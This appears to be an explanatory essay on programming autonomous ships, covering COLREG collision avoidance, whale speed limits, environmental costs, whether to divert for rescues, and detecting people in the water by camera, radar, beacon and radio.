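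The study doesn't report how close the ships came, how severe the collisions were or how many people might have been hurt, and its training reward doesn't measure harm to people. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the destination, loses 50 for a collision and loses 40 for stopping. On those numbers alone, an agent that could only stop or continue would score better by continuing unless the chance of a collision exceeded 90 percent. (If p is that chance, continuing earns 50 − 100p on average, which is more than −40 when p is below 0.9.) The filter prevents the agent from acting on this incentive in the encounters it covers. Krasowski and Althoff penalise stopping because a stopped ship learns little in their simulator, which is reasonable for training. A company that reused the reward in a ship expected to stop for survivors would be training it to avoid stopping.

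### Avoiding ships and shallow water together

The proof excludes fixed obstacles, but near a coast a turn that avoids a ferry may run the ship onto a sandbank. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), of Texas A&M University and ABS, address both collision and grounding in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*.

Their method works with velocities instead of paths. For each nearby vessel there is a set of velocities that would lead to a collision if both ships kept going, called a velocity obstacle. The software enlarges this set to allow for errors in the other vessel's position and speed. It then draws a straight line along one edge of the set and requires the ship's velocity to stay on the safe side of it. COLREG determines which edge, and therefore which way the ship turns. Among the velocities that satisfy every such limit, the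 software chooses the one nearest to the velocity the ship would otherwise have had:

minimise |v − v_planned|, subject to all the limits

All these limits are hard constraints. The software represents shoals as circles and treats them like stationary vessels. In tests on two shoal shapes, four circles covered each shoal but also covered extra water equal to 30 to 33 percent of its area. Placing the circles more precisely reduced this to 23 to 25 percent. Overestimating the shoal's area keeps the ship from running aground, but in a narrow channel it could block the only way past a small boat.

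Patil and colleagues report two simulated encounters on a 7-kilometre passage. In one, a ship approached head-on and the smallest distance was about 552 metres. In the other, a second ship also crossed from starboard, and the smallest distance was about 597 metres. The autonomous ship followed the relevant rules both times, but its path was about 12 percent longer than the direct one. No calculation of a safe velocity took more than 6 milliseconds, so computing time does not prevent such software from being used on a ship. However, two successful runs provide almost no evidence of reliability, and neither included a small boat or a person in the water.

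### Why good seamanship is hard to formalise

A formula requires a complete list of the facts it depends on. The drafters of COLREG included Rule 2, on good seamanship, because they couldn't list every relevant fact.

Engineers also disagree about the numbers that the more specific rules leave open. Two ships meet head-on when their courses are nearly opposite. Johansen and colleagues accept a difference of up to 22.5 degrees, while Krasowski and Althoff and Patil and colleagues use 5. Patil and colleagues also mention earlier studies that used 15. If two ships are 10 degrees away from opposite courses, both should turn to starboard under the 22.5-degree limit, but under the 5-degree limit one of them is the stand-on vessel and would break the rule by making that turn. A claim of full compliance therefore means compliance with one team's version of COLREG, and the figures from different studies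 aren't comparable.

In traffic with three or more ships, a ship may have to both hold its course for a vessel on its port side and turn for another on its starboard side. Krasowski and Althoff argue that COLREG doesn't settle such conflicts and that regulators will have to, which is why their proof covers only two ships. A method based on penalties always produces an answer for any number of ships, but nobody can prove that the answer is lawful. Officers handle these conflicts through seamanship, often by slowing down early enough to prevent them.

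Engineers have quantified some of what officers do. He et al. published a quantitative analysis of seamanship in 2017, which Krasowski and Althoff group with methods that use geometric thresholds. In 2021, Stankiewicz and Kobilarov proposed joining short standard manoeuvres into plans that reflect good seamanship. Krasowski and Althoff object that such methods usually don't capture how the rules unfold over time, and often leave unclear how their designers interpreted COLREG.

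Some parts of seamanship translate well into algorithms. The 20-degree minimum turn makes a ship's intended manoeuvre visible, the penalty for changing plans makes its movements predictable, and testing for errors in speed and direction makes it cautious when there is reason to be. Engineers can also take thresholds from collision judgments or from records of what officers do, although these records show common practice, which may not be good practice.

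The remaining problems are mostly things that nobody thought to include. A loaded ship that passes a rowing boat at 250 metres and full speed could satisfy every formula described here and still swamp the boat with its wash, because none of these programs accounts for wash. An engineer could easily add a term for it, and should, but would still have to think of the next omission. A reasonable approach is to treat formal rules as a minimum and give the ship a general instruction for unfamiliar situations, such as slowing down, keeping clear and calling a person. This covers much of what a cautious officer does when puzzled.

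### When no safe manoeuvre is left

The difference between penalties and hard constraints matters most when the software can't find a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. Johansen and colleagues turned their limits into penalties so that the ship could still choose the best available manoeuvre in that situation. The severity term C would be most useful then, but they didn't simulate such a case. Without values of K that represent people, the software would mainly minimise the speed of impact.

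If no velocity satisfies all the limits, Patil and colleagues' software sets the target speed to zero. This rule is simple and often right, but a ship can't stop at once. A ship travelling at 10 metres per second needs about a kilometre to stop if it brakes at 0.048 metres per second squared, which is Krasowski and Althoff's limit for normal operation and the gentlest full braking rate in these models. If there are swimmers 400 metres ahead and a pier to starboard, steering will determine who is hurt, but the order to stop doesn't specify where to steer while the ship slows.

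A stopped ship also drifts. In one of Johansen and colleagues' simulations, the ship was overtaking a slower vessel while two others approached from each side, in a side wind of 5 metres per second. The software would have stopped the ship for some time if its predictions had ignored the wind. Because they included it, stopping no longer counted as safe, and the ship made two turns to starboard. A designer who makes "stop" the universal fallback state should test it with wind and current.

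Engineers can also try to keep the ship out of such situations. In supervisory risk control, a program that supervises the navigation software continually estimates the danger and changes the ship's speed, safety margins or operating mode as the estimate rises. Johansen and colleagues suggest a simple version that increases the safe distance when another vessel moves unpredictably. Similarly, a ship with an unreliable engine could keep further from a lee shore, towards which the wind would drive it, so that a tug has time to arrive if the engine fails.

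A ship whose engine is about to fail may have to choose where to run aground. In an invented case, the choice depends heavily on the cost assigned to harming people. A crewless ship has enough power left to reach either a rocky islet, where it would suffer $6 million of damage, or a mudbank beside a marina, where it would suffer $1 million. Grounding at the marina would also cause 0.05 expected deaths among people in small boats.

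| What the software counts | Islet | Marina | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the ship only | $6 million | $1 million | Marina |
| Damage, plus $3 million per expected death | $6 million | $1.15 million | Marina |
| Damage, plus $8.7 million per expected death | $6 million | $1.435 million | Marina |
| Damage, with a limit of 0.001 expected deaths | $6 million | Not allowed | Islet |

Neither of the two values of life discussed for IMO safety rules changes the decision; only a value above $100 million would. Yet few people would defend exposing a marina to a 5 percent chance of a death to save a shipowner $5 million. A hard constraint on risk to outsiders gives the better answer here.

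### Steering towards people instead of away from them

Johansen, Eriksen, Krasowski, Patil and their colleagues all test ships that try to reach a destination while avoiding everything else. None simulates a ship that leaves its route to help someone. Adding such a rescue seems at first to be a small change, since a planner could replace the ship's destination with the position of a life raft and otherwise run as before.

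These programs would fail in the last few hundred metres of a rescue because they treat a raft on the radar as an obstacle. Eriksen and colleagues' software penalises the boat for coming within 125 to 250 metres of a tracked object, depending on the direction. Johansen and colleagues' does the same within the safe distance, and Patil and colleagues' rules out any velocity that would end in contact. A ship could arrive promptly and then circle the survivors, too far away for them to swim to it. If the designers removed the raft from the list of obstacles to fix this, the ship could run it down.

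Rescue therefore needs a separate approach mode, in which the ship may come closer only as it slows down. A hard constraint should still protect people in the water around the raft, and the software should account for the ship's wash and its drift after it stops. Engineers could build and test such a mode with existing methods. A useful simulation would place a raft and several swimmers at random near the ship, add wind and radar errors, and measure how long the ship took to arrive, its speed at 50 metres, and how often it struck anyone.

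## Environmental duties in routing and manoeuvring software

Programming a ship to stay out of a marked area is much easier than programming it to approach a life raft. Many environmental duties are defined by a line on a chart, a date, a speed or the sulphur content of a fuel, all of which software can check. Others concern harm that nobody sees happening or that appears decades later. A program can weigh that harm against other things only if someone has given it a numerical value, and governments have agreed on very few such values.

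### Slowing down for whales

A ship off the US east coast can obey the main rule for protecting whales without ever detecting one. Since 2008, most vessels at least 65 feet (20 metres) long have had to keep to 10 knots in certain areas during the months when North Atlantic right whales usually gather there. In software this is a single hard constraint:

if the ship is inside area A and the date falls in A's season, then speed ≤ 10 knots

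The Marine Mammal Commission (2026), a US government agency, reviewed the evidence for this rule in a letter to the fisheries service that wrote it. About 384 right whales remain. Ships are known to have killed ten in the decade before the rule and four in the decade after. Known injuries rose from 15 to 28, perhaps partly because more people were looking for them. The fall in deaths could be due to chance, since a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur about 18 percent of the time even if the rule had no effect. The studies the Commission cites are stronger evidence for slowing down. They find that slower ships strike fewer whales and kill fewer of those they strike.

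In the 2018–2019 season, 81 percent of ships complied with the speed limit. Autonomous ships should do better, since their software will apply the limit unless somebody deliberately removes it. In a pilot project that began in Massachusetts in 2024, automatic AIS reminders prompted 63 percent of speeding ships to slow down.

The rule has gaps. A large ship can kill a whale at any speed above 5 knots, so the 10-knot limit is a compromise. Boats under 65 feet are exempt, though they accounted for five of the 12 lethal strikes documented in US waters between 2008 and 2022. The areas are also based on sightings from before 2008, and the whales' movements have since changed. To fill the gaps, the government declares temporary zones where people have seen at least three right whales or instruments have detected the sound of one, and asks ships to slow down or stay away. Few ships do so, because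 compliance is voluntary. The owner of an autonomous ship therefore has to decide whether its software should treat these requests as mandatory.

A ship that agrees to slow to 10 knots in a zone 30 nautical miles across takes 3 hours to cross it, compared with a little under 2 at 16 knots. If going round the zone adds 15 miles, the longer route takes 2 hours 49 minutes at 16 knots. That is 11 minutes faster than slowing down, so software that minimised only time would go round. But fuel burned per mile rises roughly with the square of speed, so the longer route takes almost four times as much fuel (45 × 16² against 30 × 10²), and software that also counted fuel would probably go through the zone slowly.

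### Detecting the whale instead

In March 2026 the National Marine Fisheries Service (2026) announced that it was considering replacing the seasonal speed limits with other management areas and "technology-based" ways of avoiding whale strikes, to reduce the burden on business. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government, backed the effort in *Advocacy Supports NMFS Effort to Modernize Vessel Speed Rule* (2026). An autonomous ship can follow the seasonal limits by checking its position and the date against a chart, but under the change it would have to detect whales with its sensors.

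The Commission wants the present rule to stay until an alternative proves more protective. It cites a 2025 assessment which found no detection technology ready for routine use by individual ships to avoid whales in real time. Underwater microphones can't pick up a silent whale, cameras fail at night, and fog interferes with infrared. Even a clear sighting may come too late. In a study of a large cruise ship at normal speed, the crew could not take effective action for whales closer than 1,000 metres unless the ship had already slowed down. At 20 knots, a ship covers that distance in 97 seconds. Endangered Species Coalition's *NOAA Risks Extinction of Endangered Whales by Weakening Vessel Speed Rule* quotes a conservationist who argues that detecting a whale does not in itself protect it.

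The Commission lists what an assessment of strike risk should include. Put as a formula, the expected number of whales killed on a passage is roughly

encounters × P(whale near the surface) × P(no one avoids the strike) × P(strike is fatal)

A camera can reduce only the third factor, and only if the ship reacts in time. Slowing down reduces the last two, even for whales that no sensor has detected.

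When the government made the rule in 2008, it said it would consider accepting technology in place of the speed limit if it protected whales at least as well. That standard is sensible but very hard to test directly. Suppose ships at 10 knots kill a right whale once in 100,000 passages. A company would need about 300,000 passages without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cameras did no worse. Regulators would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how far away the system detects whales and how often the ship then turns or slows in time.

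### Waters a ship should keep out of

Protected areas and shallows are the easiest case, because governments have already drawn most of the boundaries. A protected area is a polygon that the planned track must not enter. For shallow water, the software calculates the clearance under the keel:

clearance = charted depth + tide − draught − squat − allowance for waves

Squat is the extra depth to which a ship sinks when it moves. For a full-bodied ship in open water, a common rule of thumb is about 0.8v²/100 metres, where v is the speed in knots. A ship with a draught of 10 metres might cross a shoal with a charted depth of 12 metres, with 1.5 metres of tide and 0.8 metres allowed for waves. Its clearance would be 1.55 metres at 12 knots and 2.19 metres at 8 knots. If the owner requires 2 metres, the software can slow the ship to 8 knots to cross the shoal.

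The margin around an area takes more thought than the boundary. A ship that loses power and drifts towards a reef at 1 knot needs 6 miles of water if the nearest tug is six hours away. A crew might repair the engine in that time, but a crewless ship has nobody aboard to do so, which gives it reason to keep further off than a crewed ship would. Too wide a margin, however, closes off water that the ship could safely use, as the circles around shoals did in the simulations of grounding avoidance.

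Emission control areas are also polygons, but they restrict what a ship burns, not where it goes. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports that the IMO has adopted one for the North-East Atlantic, extending up to 200 miles off the coasts of countries from Greenland to Portugal. From 2028, ships inside it must burn fuel with no more than 0.10 percent sulphur. The software has to start changing fuels before the ship reaches the boundary. If flushing out the old fuel takes two hours and the ship is travelling at 14 knots, the change must begin 28 nautical miles outside the area.

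A program can comply with such a rule and still do more harm than before. For example, a hypothetical ship burns 0.1 tonnes of fuel per mile and can sail either 300 miles inside the area on fuel at $750 a tonne or 340 miles outside it on fuel at $550 a tonne.

| Route | Fuel burned | Fuel cost | Sulphur in the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, at 0.10% sulphur | 30 tonnes | $22,500 | 30 kg |
| Outside, at the worldwide limit of 0.50% | 34 tonnes | $18,700 | 170 kg |

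Software that minimises cost routes the ship outside the emission control area, where it emits more carbon dioxide and over five times as much sulphur. That may still be better for people on the coast, who breathe less of it. But the company should know that its software is making this trade-off, and it can't learn that from a polygon in the constraint list.

### Fuel, carbon and the missing price

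Most route-planning software already tries to save fuel, because fuel is easy to measure and saving it also saves money. *Autonomous Passage Planning for a Polar Vessel* (2022) gives an Antarctic example, in which the planner had to route a research ship between Marguerite Bay and the Falkland Islands, with two experiments to carry out on the way. On the fastest route, the ship would break through ice in a narrow channel called the Gullet. The route that used the least fuel went round Adelaide Island instead, which took 3.12 hours longer but saved 7.2 tonnes of fuel.

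With fuel at $700 a tonne, the slower route around the ice saves $5,040, so it is cheaper overall if the ship's time costs less than about $1,600 an hour. It also avoids about 23 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which that calculation leaves out. In April 2025 governments approved a draft IMO scheme that would charge $100 a tonne for emissions above one limit and $380 above a stricter one, according to *UN approves global emissions fee for shipping* (Mishra, 2025). If those charges applied to all 23 tonnes, the break-even value of an hour would rise to about $2,350 or $4,400. A ship whose time cost $3,000 an hour would therefore break through the ice at the lower charge but go around it at the higher one.

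Neither charge is in force. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that in December 2026 delegates again postponed the decision until the next year. The European Union prices ships' carbon, but its market covers all the emissions on a voyage between two European ports and only half on a voyage to or from elsewhere, according to Libnanews' *Maritimer Transport* (2026). A program that used legal prices would therefore give a tonne of carbon dioxide full weight, half weight or none depending on the ports, although the warming effect is the same. An owner who wanted consistency would have to choose one price for all voyages.

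Engineers can calculate the trade-offs between environmental and other goals before deciding how much weight to give each goal. *A multi-objective optimization framework for reducing the impact of ship noise* (2024) does this for a ship on a fixed route. The software chooses the speed on each leg to reduce both fuel use and marine mammals' exposure to engine and propeller noise. It produces a set of plans, none of which can be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other, and a person chooses among them.

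Protecting whales and saving fuel conflict mainly because of the timetable. Suppose a 320-mile voyage takes 20 hours at 16 knots, and the ship slows to 10 knots for 40 miles where whales feed. To arrive on time, it must cover the other 280 miles at 17.5 knots, and it burns almost 10 percent more fuel than at a steady 16 knots. If it may arrive an hour and a half late, it can stay at 16 knots elsewhere and burn about 8 percent less. An owner who sets a fixed arrival time in the software therefore largely determines whether slowing for whales raises or lowers fuel use.

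A fuel figure also leaves out harm to seals on the ice or a whale under the bow. These harms are harder to encode than rescue in one respect. Distress is difficult to recognise, but once someone does, everybody agrees on what is at stake and the result is usually known within days. A ship can hit a whale without anyone noticing, and known cases account for only an estimated 36 percent of right whale deaths. A whale that survives a strike may have fewer calves years later. There is also no accepted price for a whale, and a single price would be misleading. The Commission reports that right whales can recover only if people kill fewer than one a year on average, so the death of a breeding female is a far greater loss to the species than a death in a large, healthy population.

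### The price of an oil spill

Oil is the exception, because the IMO's Formal Safety Assessment guidelines do offer a price. For spills above 0.1 tonnes, the cost in dollars is

f(V) = 42,301 × V^0.7233

where V is the number of tonnes spilled. Analysts may multiply the result by factors for uncertainty and for what society would pay to avoid a spill, but the figures here leave both at 1.

| Spill | Cost | Cost per tonne |
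|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | $42,301 | $42,301 |
| 500 tonnes | $3.8 million | $7,600 |
| 50,000 tonnes | $106 million | $2,100 |

Because the exponent is below 1, a spill 100 times as large costs only 28 times as much. This makes some sense for the clean-up, since even a modest spill requires chartering boats and flying in equipment. It makes less sense for wildlife, because birds from a neighbouring bay may recolonise an oiled one, but not if the oil has covered the whole coast.

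The formula also gives a 500-tonne spill the same cost in a mangrove swamp as off a bare cliff. *The Financial Cost of Oil Spills*, a 2024 conference paper, shows why a single curve can't be accurate everywhere. It describes a widely used set of compensation cases that includes many spills in Japan, South Korea and Europe but none in US or Chinese waters, and it states that American costs don't represent those of other countries. The paper's public data cover only tankers, whereas most cargo ships carry oil only as fuel.

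When Germany and IACS proposed the higher value of a life, they suggested more sources of spill data but did not propose changing the spill-cost coefficients. Designers should still check the coefficients in the latest revision. If only the value of a life changed, the spill that counts as much as one death grew from about 360 tonnes at the old $3 million to about 1,580 tonnes at the proposed $8.7 million. Probably no one intended either figure, since the two prices were not designed for weighing lives against oil spills.

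### Whether the environment may delay a rescue

The raft example from the formal models can now include the sea. Diverting cost $40,000 and was worthwhile, at $3 million a life, if the alert had more than a 1.7 percent chance of being real. Suppose the way to the raft passes a reef, with a 1 percent chance that the ship runs aground and spills 500 tonnes of fuel. The expected cost of the spill is about $38,000, so the ship diverts when

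p × $2,370,000 > $40,000 + $38,000

which requires p to exceed 3.3 percent. The threshold roughly doubles, even without counting damage to the ship. A loaded tanker changes the result much more:

| Spill if the ship runs aground (1% chance) | Probability needed at $3 million a life | At $8.7 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 500 tonnes | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 50,000 tonnes | 46% | 16% |

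When a distress alert is doubtful, the software can fairly consider the risk of an oil spill. The owner pays for the fuel and lost time, but a spill would hurt fishermen and wildlife that have no part in the decision. The ship should still check the alert first, which it can usually do from deep water.

The case is different when four people are confirmed to be in the raft. The formula would then send the cargo ship unless its chance of grounding exceeded 61 percent, but it would keep the tanker away at anything above 2.2 percent. Many people would hesitate to send a loaded tanker across a reef at those odds, and the treaties may well excuse the Master. But someone has to claim that excuse and sign the log, and a calculation made in an office, with a spill curve that ignores the reef's location, is a poor substitute for that person's decision. The tanker often has a better option than crossing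 the reef or staying away, such as stopping outside it and floating a liferaft down to the people.

Environmental harm should count for more in choosing the route to a rescue than in deciding whether to go. If going round the reef takes 15 minutes longer and the people are dry, in warm waters, with a working radio, the ship should go round. If four people are swimming in cold water and each one's chance of survival falls by two percentage points in that time, the delay adds 0.08 expected deaths. At $3 million a life, that is a loss of $240,000, far more than the $38,000 of expected oil damage from the cargo ship. Part of the grounding risk should also be counted as a risk to life, because a ship stuck on a reef won't reach anybody.

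Speed limits that protect whales need an explicit exception for rescues. If a raft is 20 miles away inside a whale area, a ship takes two hours to reach it at 10 knots and an hour and a quarter at 16, so software that treated the 10-knot limit as a hard constraint would delay the rescue by 45 minutes. The US rule exempts search and rescue vessels, and lets other ships go faster where conditions severely restrict their manoeuvring. A cargo ship answering a distress call doesn't clearly fit either provision, though SOLAS requires its Master to go with all speed. It would be better for the software to treat the limit as a default that a confirmed rescue overrides, while still looking for whales and logging that the ship exceeded the limit. Under the US rule, Masters must already log any speed above the limit that they justify on safety grounds, but nobody collects the entries, and the Marine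 Mammal Commission wants an electronic system to do so.

Exhaust emissions should not affect whether the ship goes to a rescue. If half of the $40,000 detour is fuel at $600 a tonne, burning it releases about 104 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A carbon price of $380 a tonne would add $39,400 to the cost of the detour, raising the threshold for going by almost the same amount as the risk of the oil spill did. A company could cause this unintentionally by using one carbon price in all its routing software.

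### A tiny gain in safety and a great deal of oil

The opposite mistake is to rank life above everything else without limit. A crewless ship stuck on a mudbank, for example, might be able to float free on this tide by pumping 500 tonnes of fuel overboard, or wait for a tug whose crew would face a one-in-a-million risk of a death. Software that follows a strict lexicographic ordering would pump out the fuel to avoid even that small risk, which amounts to paying $3.8 trillion for each life saved. MARPOL's exception wouldn't cover the discharge, because it isn't necessary to save anyone or to secure the ship's safety.

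A weighted cost function gets this case right, because at $3 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk of death counts for only $3. But it fails badly if the only way to save a man from certain death is to spill 500 tonnes. His life would count for $3 million and the spill for $3.8 million, so the ship would let him die. If a life were valued at $8.7 million, the ship would save him, but not if doing so meant spilling 2,000 tonnes.

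The software avoids both results if it picks the least polluting action within the band used earlier to choose between three routes, which covers every action within 0.001 expected deaths of the safest. The ship on the mudbank then waits for the tug, and the drowning man is saved. The designer also needs to set a minimum amount of pollution that counts, or the ship might accept an extra 0.0009 expected deaths to avoid spilling a cupful of oil. Even with that minimum, if one action avoids a spill of 50,000 tonnes but carries 0.002 more expected deaths than another, it falls outside the band and the software chooses the spill, which works out at $53 billion per life. Widening the band would fix that case but allow more risk to people in every ordinary one. For spills on this scale, it makes more sense to have the software stop the comparison and call the Master, with a cautious fallback state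 ready in case nobody answers.

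## Trials at sea: finding people in distress and getting them aboard

The software must detect a person in the water before it can alert the Master, and if the Master decides to go, the ship must be able to help when it arrives. Makers of detection systems now report success rates above 95 percent, though at short range. There is much less evidence on getting people aboard. In the clearest case of a crewless boat picking people up at sea, the two people were apparently uninjured and the water was warm.

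### How small a swimmer looks

Little more than a swimmer's head is visible from a ship. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) notes that people in aerial footage may fill only a few pixels, and that poor light and fast camera movement make them even harder to detect. According to *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023), a thermal camera can detect a person from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels if people are the only targets expected and false alarms aren't a major concern.

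The range then follows from geometry. If a camera has N pixels across a field of view of angle θ, an object of width w at distance R covers

n = N × w / (2R × tan(θ/2)) pixels

A thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 30-degree view shows a head 25 centimetres wide as 5 pixels wide at about 60 metres. A 5-degree lens extends this distance to about 370 metres, but its view there is only 32 metres wide, and the ship would need 72 such views to cover the whole horizon. One camera could sweep the horizon instead, but it would cover any given patch of water only a small part of the time.

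Waves reduce the range further. A camera 20 metres above the water looks down at a person 300 metres away along a slope of 1 in 15, so a crest one metre higher than the person's head hides the 15 metres of water behind it. At 1,000 metres the same crest hides 50 metres, which may be the whole trough. If the camera is only 2 metres up, on a small boat, the crest hides 150 metres even at 300 metres. The person may then appear only for a moment on top of a wave, so software that combines several minutes of video should do better than software that judges each image separately.

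### Heat and radar

*Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* favours thermal cameras because wave crests and shadows cause fewer detection errors with them than with ordinary cameras. Thermal cameras also work in the dark, though not well in fog.

A liferaft is much easier to detect than a swimmer. *The Impact of the Improved Search Object Detection* includes thermal images of a rescue vessel and a raft with five people in it, at distances of 0.5 to 0.9 nautical miles. It also reports that the warmest point on a 20-person raft was 1.4°C when the raft was empty, 3.2°C just after ten men climbed in and 4.4°C twenty minutes later. A ship might therefore be able to tell an occupied raft from an empty one, which would save a good deal of unnecessary searching. But the difference is only three degrees, and it would presumably be smaller with one person aboard. Less heat would probably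 also show through a better-insulated raft, such as the double-canopy prototype in the same study. Designers shouldn't let the software treat a cold raft as empty.

Radar has a longer range than cameras and works in fog, so it is well suited to finding boats and rafts before a camera identifies them. It is poor at finding a bare head among waves. A lifejacket with a small AIS transmitter largely solves this problem by marking the wearer's position on the displays of ships within a few miles, but the people in most danger seldom have one.

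### What a 97 percent detection rate means

The international standard for man-overboard detection, ISO 21195, requires systems to detect at least 95 percent of falls and to raise no more than one false alarm a day, according to Maritime Magazines' *Safety @ Sea*. It applies to people falling from the ship that carries the system. A crewless cargo ship normally has nobody aboard to fall. It needs to find people who entered the water from another vessel hours earlier, and a system that meets the standard could still be bad at this.

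The Scottish company Zelim has tested its camera system, ZOE, on people already in the water. WorkBoat reports a detection accuracy of 96.8 percent at 337 metres but doesn't give the sea state. A ship making 12 knots covers 337 metres in 55 seconds, which is enough time to steer clear of a swimmer ahead, mark the position and begin to turn back. A loaded ship couldn't stop in that distance.

In another trial, with simulated man-overboard exercises, Zelim reported a 97 percent detection rate and fewer false alarms than the standard allows, according to longform.social. How much the detection rate proves depends on the number of exercises. If the system detected 29 people out of 30, its true rate could be as low as 83 percent, whereas 970 out of 1,000 would make a true rate below about 96 percent unlikely.

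Human lookouts often miss people in the water. Andy Telling of Zelim, quoted in *Safety @ Sea*, says that coast guards assume a 20 percent chance of detecting a person on one search pass. If each pass were independent, five passes would find the person 67 percent of the time. Telling has a commercial interest, since he sells an alternative to human lookouts, and his figure isn't directly comparable with ZOE's, because a search pass covers a wide area while the camera test used a known range. Still, a good camera that never tires would probably give a ship a better lookout than many have now.

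False alarms are a bigger problem for a ship that watches for strangers all day. Suppose it passes a person in the water once in ten years, detects 95 percent of them, and raises one false alarm a day. Then only about one alarm in 3,800 is real, barely above the one-in-4,700 chance that justified checking in the raft example, where four lives were at stake. An operator who has dismissed 500 alarms in a row may also fail to check the next one properly. For the alarm to be useful, a shipping company would have to require far fewer false alarms than the standard allows.

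### Why image datasets can mislead

Engineers usually develop detectors on collections of labelled images. *SeaDronesSee* (2021) introduced one of the best known, made by filming test swimmers in open water from several drones. Such datasets let engineers compare detectors on identical images, but a good score doesn't establish that a ship will notice someone drowning.

The first difficulty is that trials use volunteers who are awake, able to swim and in the water only when conditions have been judged safe. An exhausted person floats lower, may be face down and may wear dark clothes. One maker of a man-overboard system began training it on pictures of people jumping into a pool. Camera position also matters, since a drone films a whole body from above, while a ship's camera films a head across the waves. *UAV-Based Person Detection with Frame and Event Sensors* cites earlier studies showing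 that results depend strongly on altitude, camera angle, weather and how representative the training images are.

Some maritime datasets have no labels for people. The thermal-camera contest in the *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) used images from German, British and Dutch waters with labels only for vessels and navigational objects, so a program could win without being able to recognise a person.

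The contest's scoring is also poorly suited to rescue. A program draws a box around each object, and the organisers divide the area this box shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. The box counts only if the result is at least 0.50, and the final score averages over stricter limits up to 0.95. Suppose the correct box around a distant swimmer is 5 by 5 pixels and the program's box is the same size but one pixel too far right and one too low. The boxes share 16 pixels out of 34, or 0.47, so the program's box counts as wrong, even though it would show a rescuer where the swimmer is.

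This scoring can make a detector look worse than it is, but a small test set can make it look better. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 864,000 a day. A program that falsely reports a person in one image in 100,000 would look excellent on a test set of a few thousand, but would raise eight or nine false alarms a day at sea.

### Searching from the air

A drone avoids the problem that low cameras have in high waves. New Atlas' *Life-saving autonomous drone could find people who fall off ships* describes a prototype from the Technical University of Denmark that can take off from a moving ship. It weighs 24.8 kilograms, carries ordinary, infrared and thermal cameras, flies for about 30 minutes and can search up to one square kilometre. The finished version is meant to drop an inflatable lifejacket that transmits its position.

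One square kilometre is a small area for a search at sea. If a person could have drifted in any direction at up to half a knot, the search area is 0.3 square kilometres after 20 minutes and 1.2 after 40. Good predictions of drift shrink it considerably. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026) describes a system that uses the ship's weather measurements to estimate how likely the person is to be in each part of the area, and directs the drone accordingly. The recommended search method kept a high success rate however well the drone's detector performed, but it has not yet been tested in large field trials. A crewless ship answering a call from another vessel would often arrive hours after the fall, when the area to search is much larger.

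Doubling the drone's height doubles the width of the strip it can search but halves the number of pixels across each person. Flying faster covers more water but blurs the image. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* explores reducing this blur with a camera that records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking complete pictures. Such a camera also copes better with large differences in brightness. The paper's comparison relies on existing rescue footage, so it is closer to a dataset study than a sea trial.

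Volunteers from Canada's Civil Air Search and Rescue Association tried ZOE with a drone during a national exercise off British Columbia in September 2024. Offshore Engineer's *Zelim Showcases Its MOB Detection Solution in Canada* calls the demonstration successful but gives no detection rate.

### Understanding a spoken Mayday

Many people in trouble will call for help on an ordinary voice radio. A program that listens for them has to separate speech from static, turn it into text, decide whether it is a distress call, and extract who is calling, where they are and what is wrong. An error at any stage can make the result wrong.

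The position is the most error-prone part, because every word in it matters. If a program recognises each word correctly 95 percent of the time, it gets a 12-word position entirely right only 54 percent of the time (0.95¹²). At 99 percent per word, this rises to 89 percent. Some errors also matter far more than others, since an error of one degree of latitude misplaces the boat by 60 nautical miles and an error of one minute by only one.

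Interpreting a distress call is harder than transcribing it. The word "Mayday" also occurs when a ship relays someone else's call, when a coast station tells others to keep silent, and in exercises. A frightened passenger on a small boat may never say it, and may instead shout in a language the program doesn't know or say only that there is water in the boat. Software that responded only to the correct procedure would miss calls from people who had never been trained in it.

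Several checks can make such a program safer. It can compare the spoken position with any digital distress call or AIS track, ask the caller to repeat a doubtful number, and send the recording and transcript to an operator ashore. A short voice recording needs little bandwidth, so the ship can usually send it even over a poor link. The program should alert the operator unless it is almost certain that a call is irrelevant, since listening to an irrelevant recording takes a person only a few seconds.

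### False alerts from beacons

Satellite beacons give a clear identity and often a precise position, but most of their alerts are false. Published false-alert rates vary between countries and years, and commonly exceed 90 percent. People set beacons off while testing or servicing them, waves knock them out of their brackets, and owners throw old ones away with the battery still connected.

Coast guards therefore start by making phone calls. Each beacon transmits a code that should match a register entry naming the vessel, its owner and an emergency contact. The rescue coordination centre calls the owner and the emergency contact, tries to reach the vessel by radio, checks its AIS track and asks the harbour whether the vessel is still at its berth. If the owner finds the beacon in a garage, the case is over in minutes. An unregistered beacon is much harder to check, and the centre may have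 to send an aircraft or ask a ship to look.

A high false-alert rate doesn't justify ignoring beacons. If 95 percent of alerts are false, one in 20 is real, and in the raft example even the cost-based rule sent the ship at those odds. By the time a rescue centre asks a particular ship to divert, it has usually ruled out many of the innocent explanations, so the alert is more likely to be real than the general rate suggests. Designers should have the software use the centre's latest assessment rather than apply a fixed discount to every beacon.

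The digital distress button on a ship's radio causes similar trouble, since people press it by accident. A responsible crew then cancels the alert by voice, so an autonomous ship that processes only the digital message could set off to help a crew that has already cancelled its alert.

### An ocean crossing by rules

The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship* crossed the Atlantic in 2022 with nobody aboard. ProMare, a marine research organisation, built the 15-metre trimaran with IBM. Its software combined data from cameras, radar and AIS to identify hazards, then used a rule engine that IBM had originally sold to businesses such as banks for automating decisions. The engineers wrote collision rules into the engine as explicit conditions and consequences, which made it possible to trace which rule had led to a manoeuvre.

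The crossing tested the machinery as much as the software. A first attempt in 2021 ended after a few days because of a mechanical fault. The vessel left Plymouth, England, in April 2022. It diverted to the Azores with an electrical problem and later put in at Halifax, Canada, with another, though a crew might have fixed either one at sea. It reached Plymouth, Massachusetts, at the end of June.

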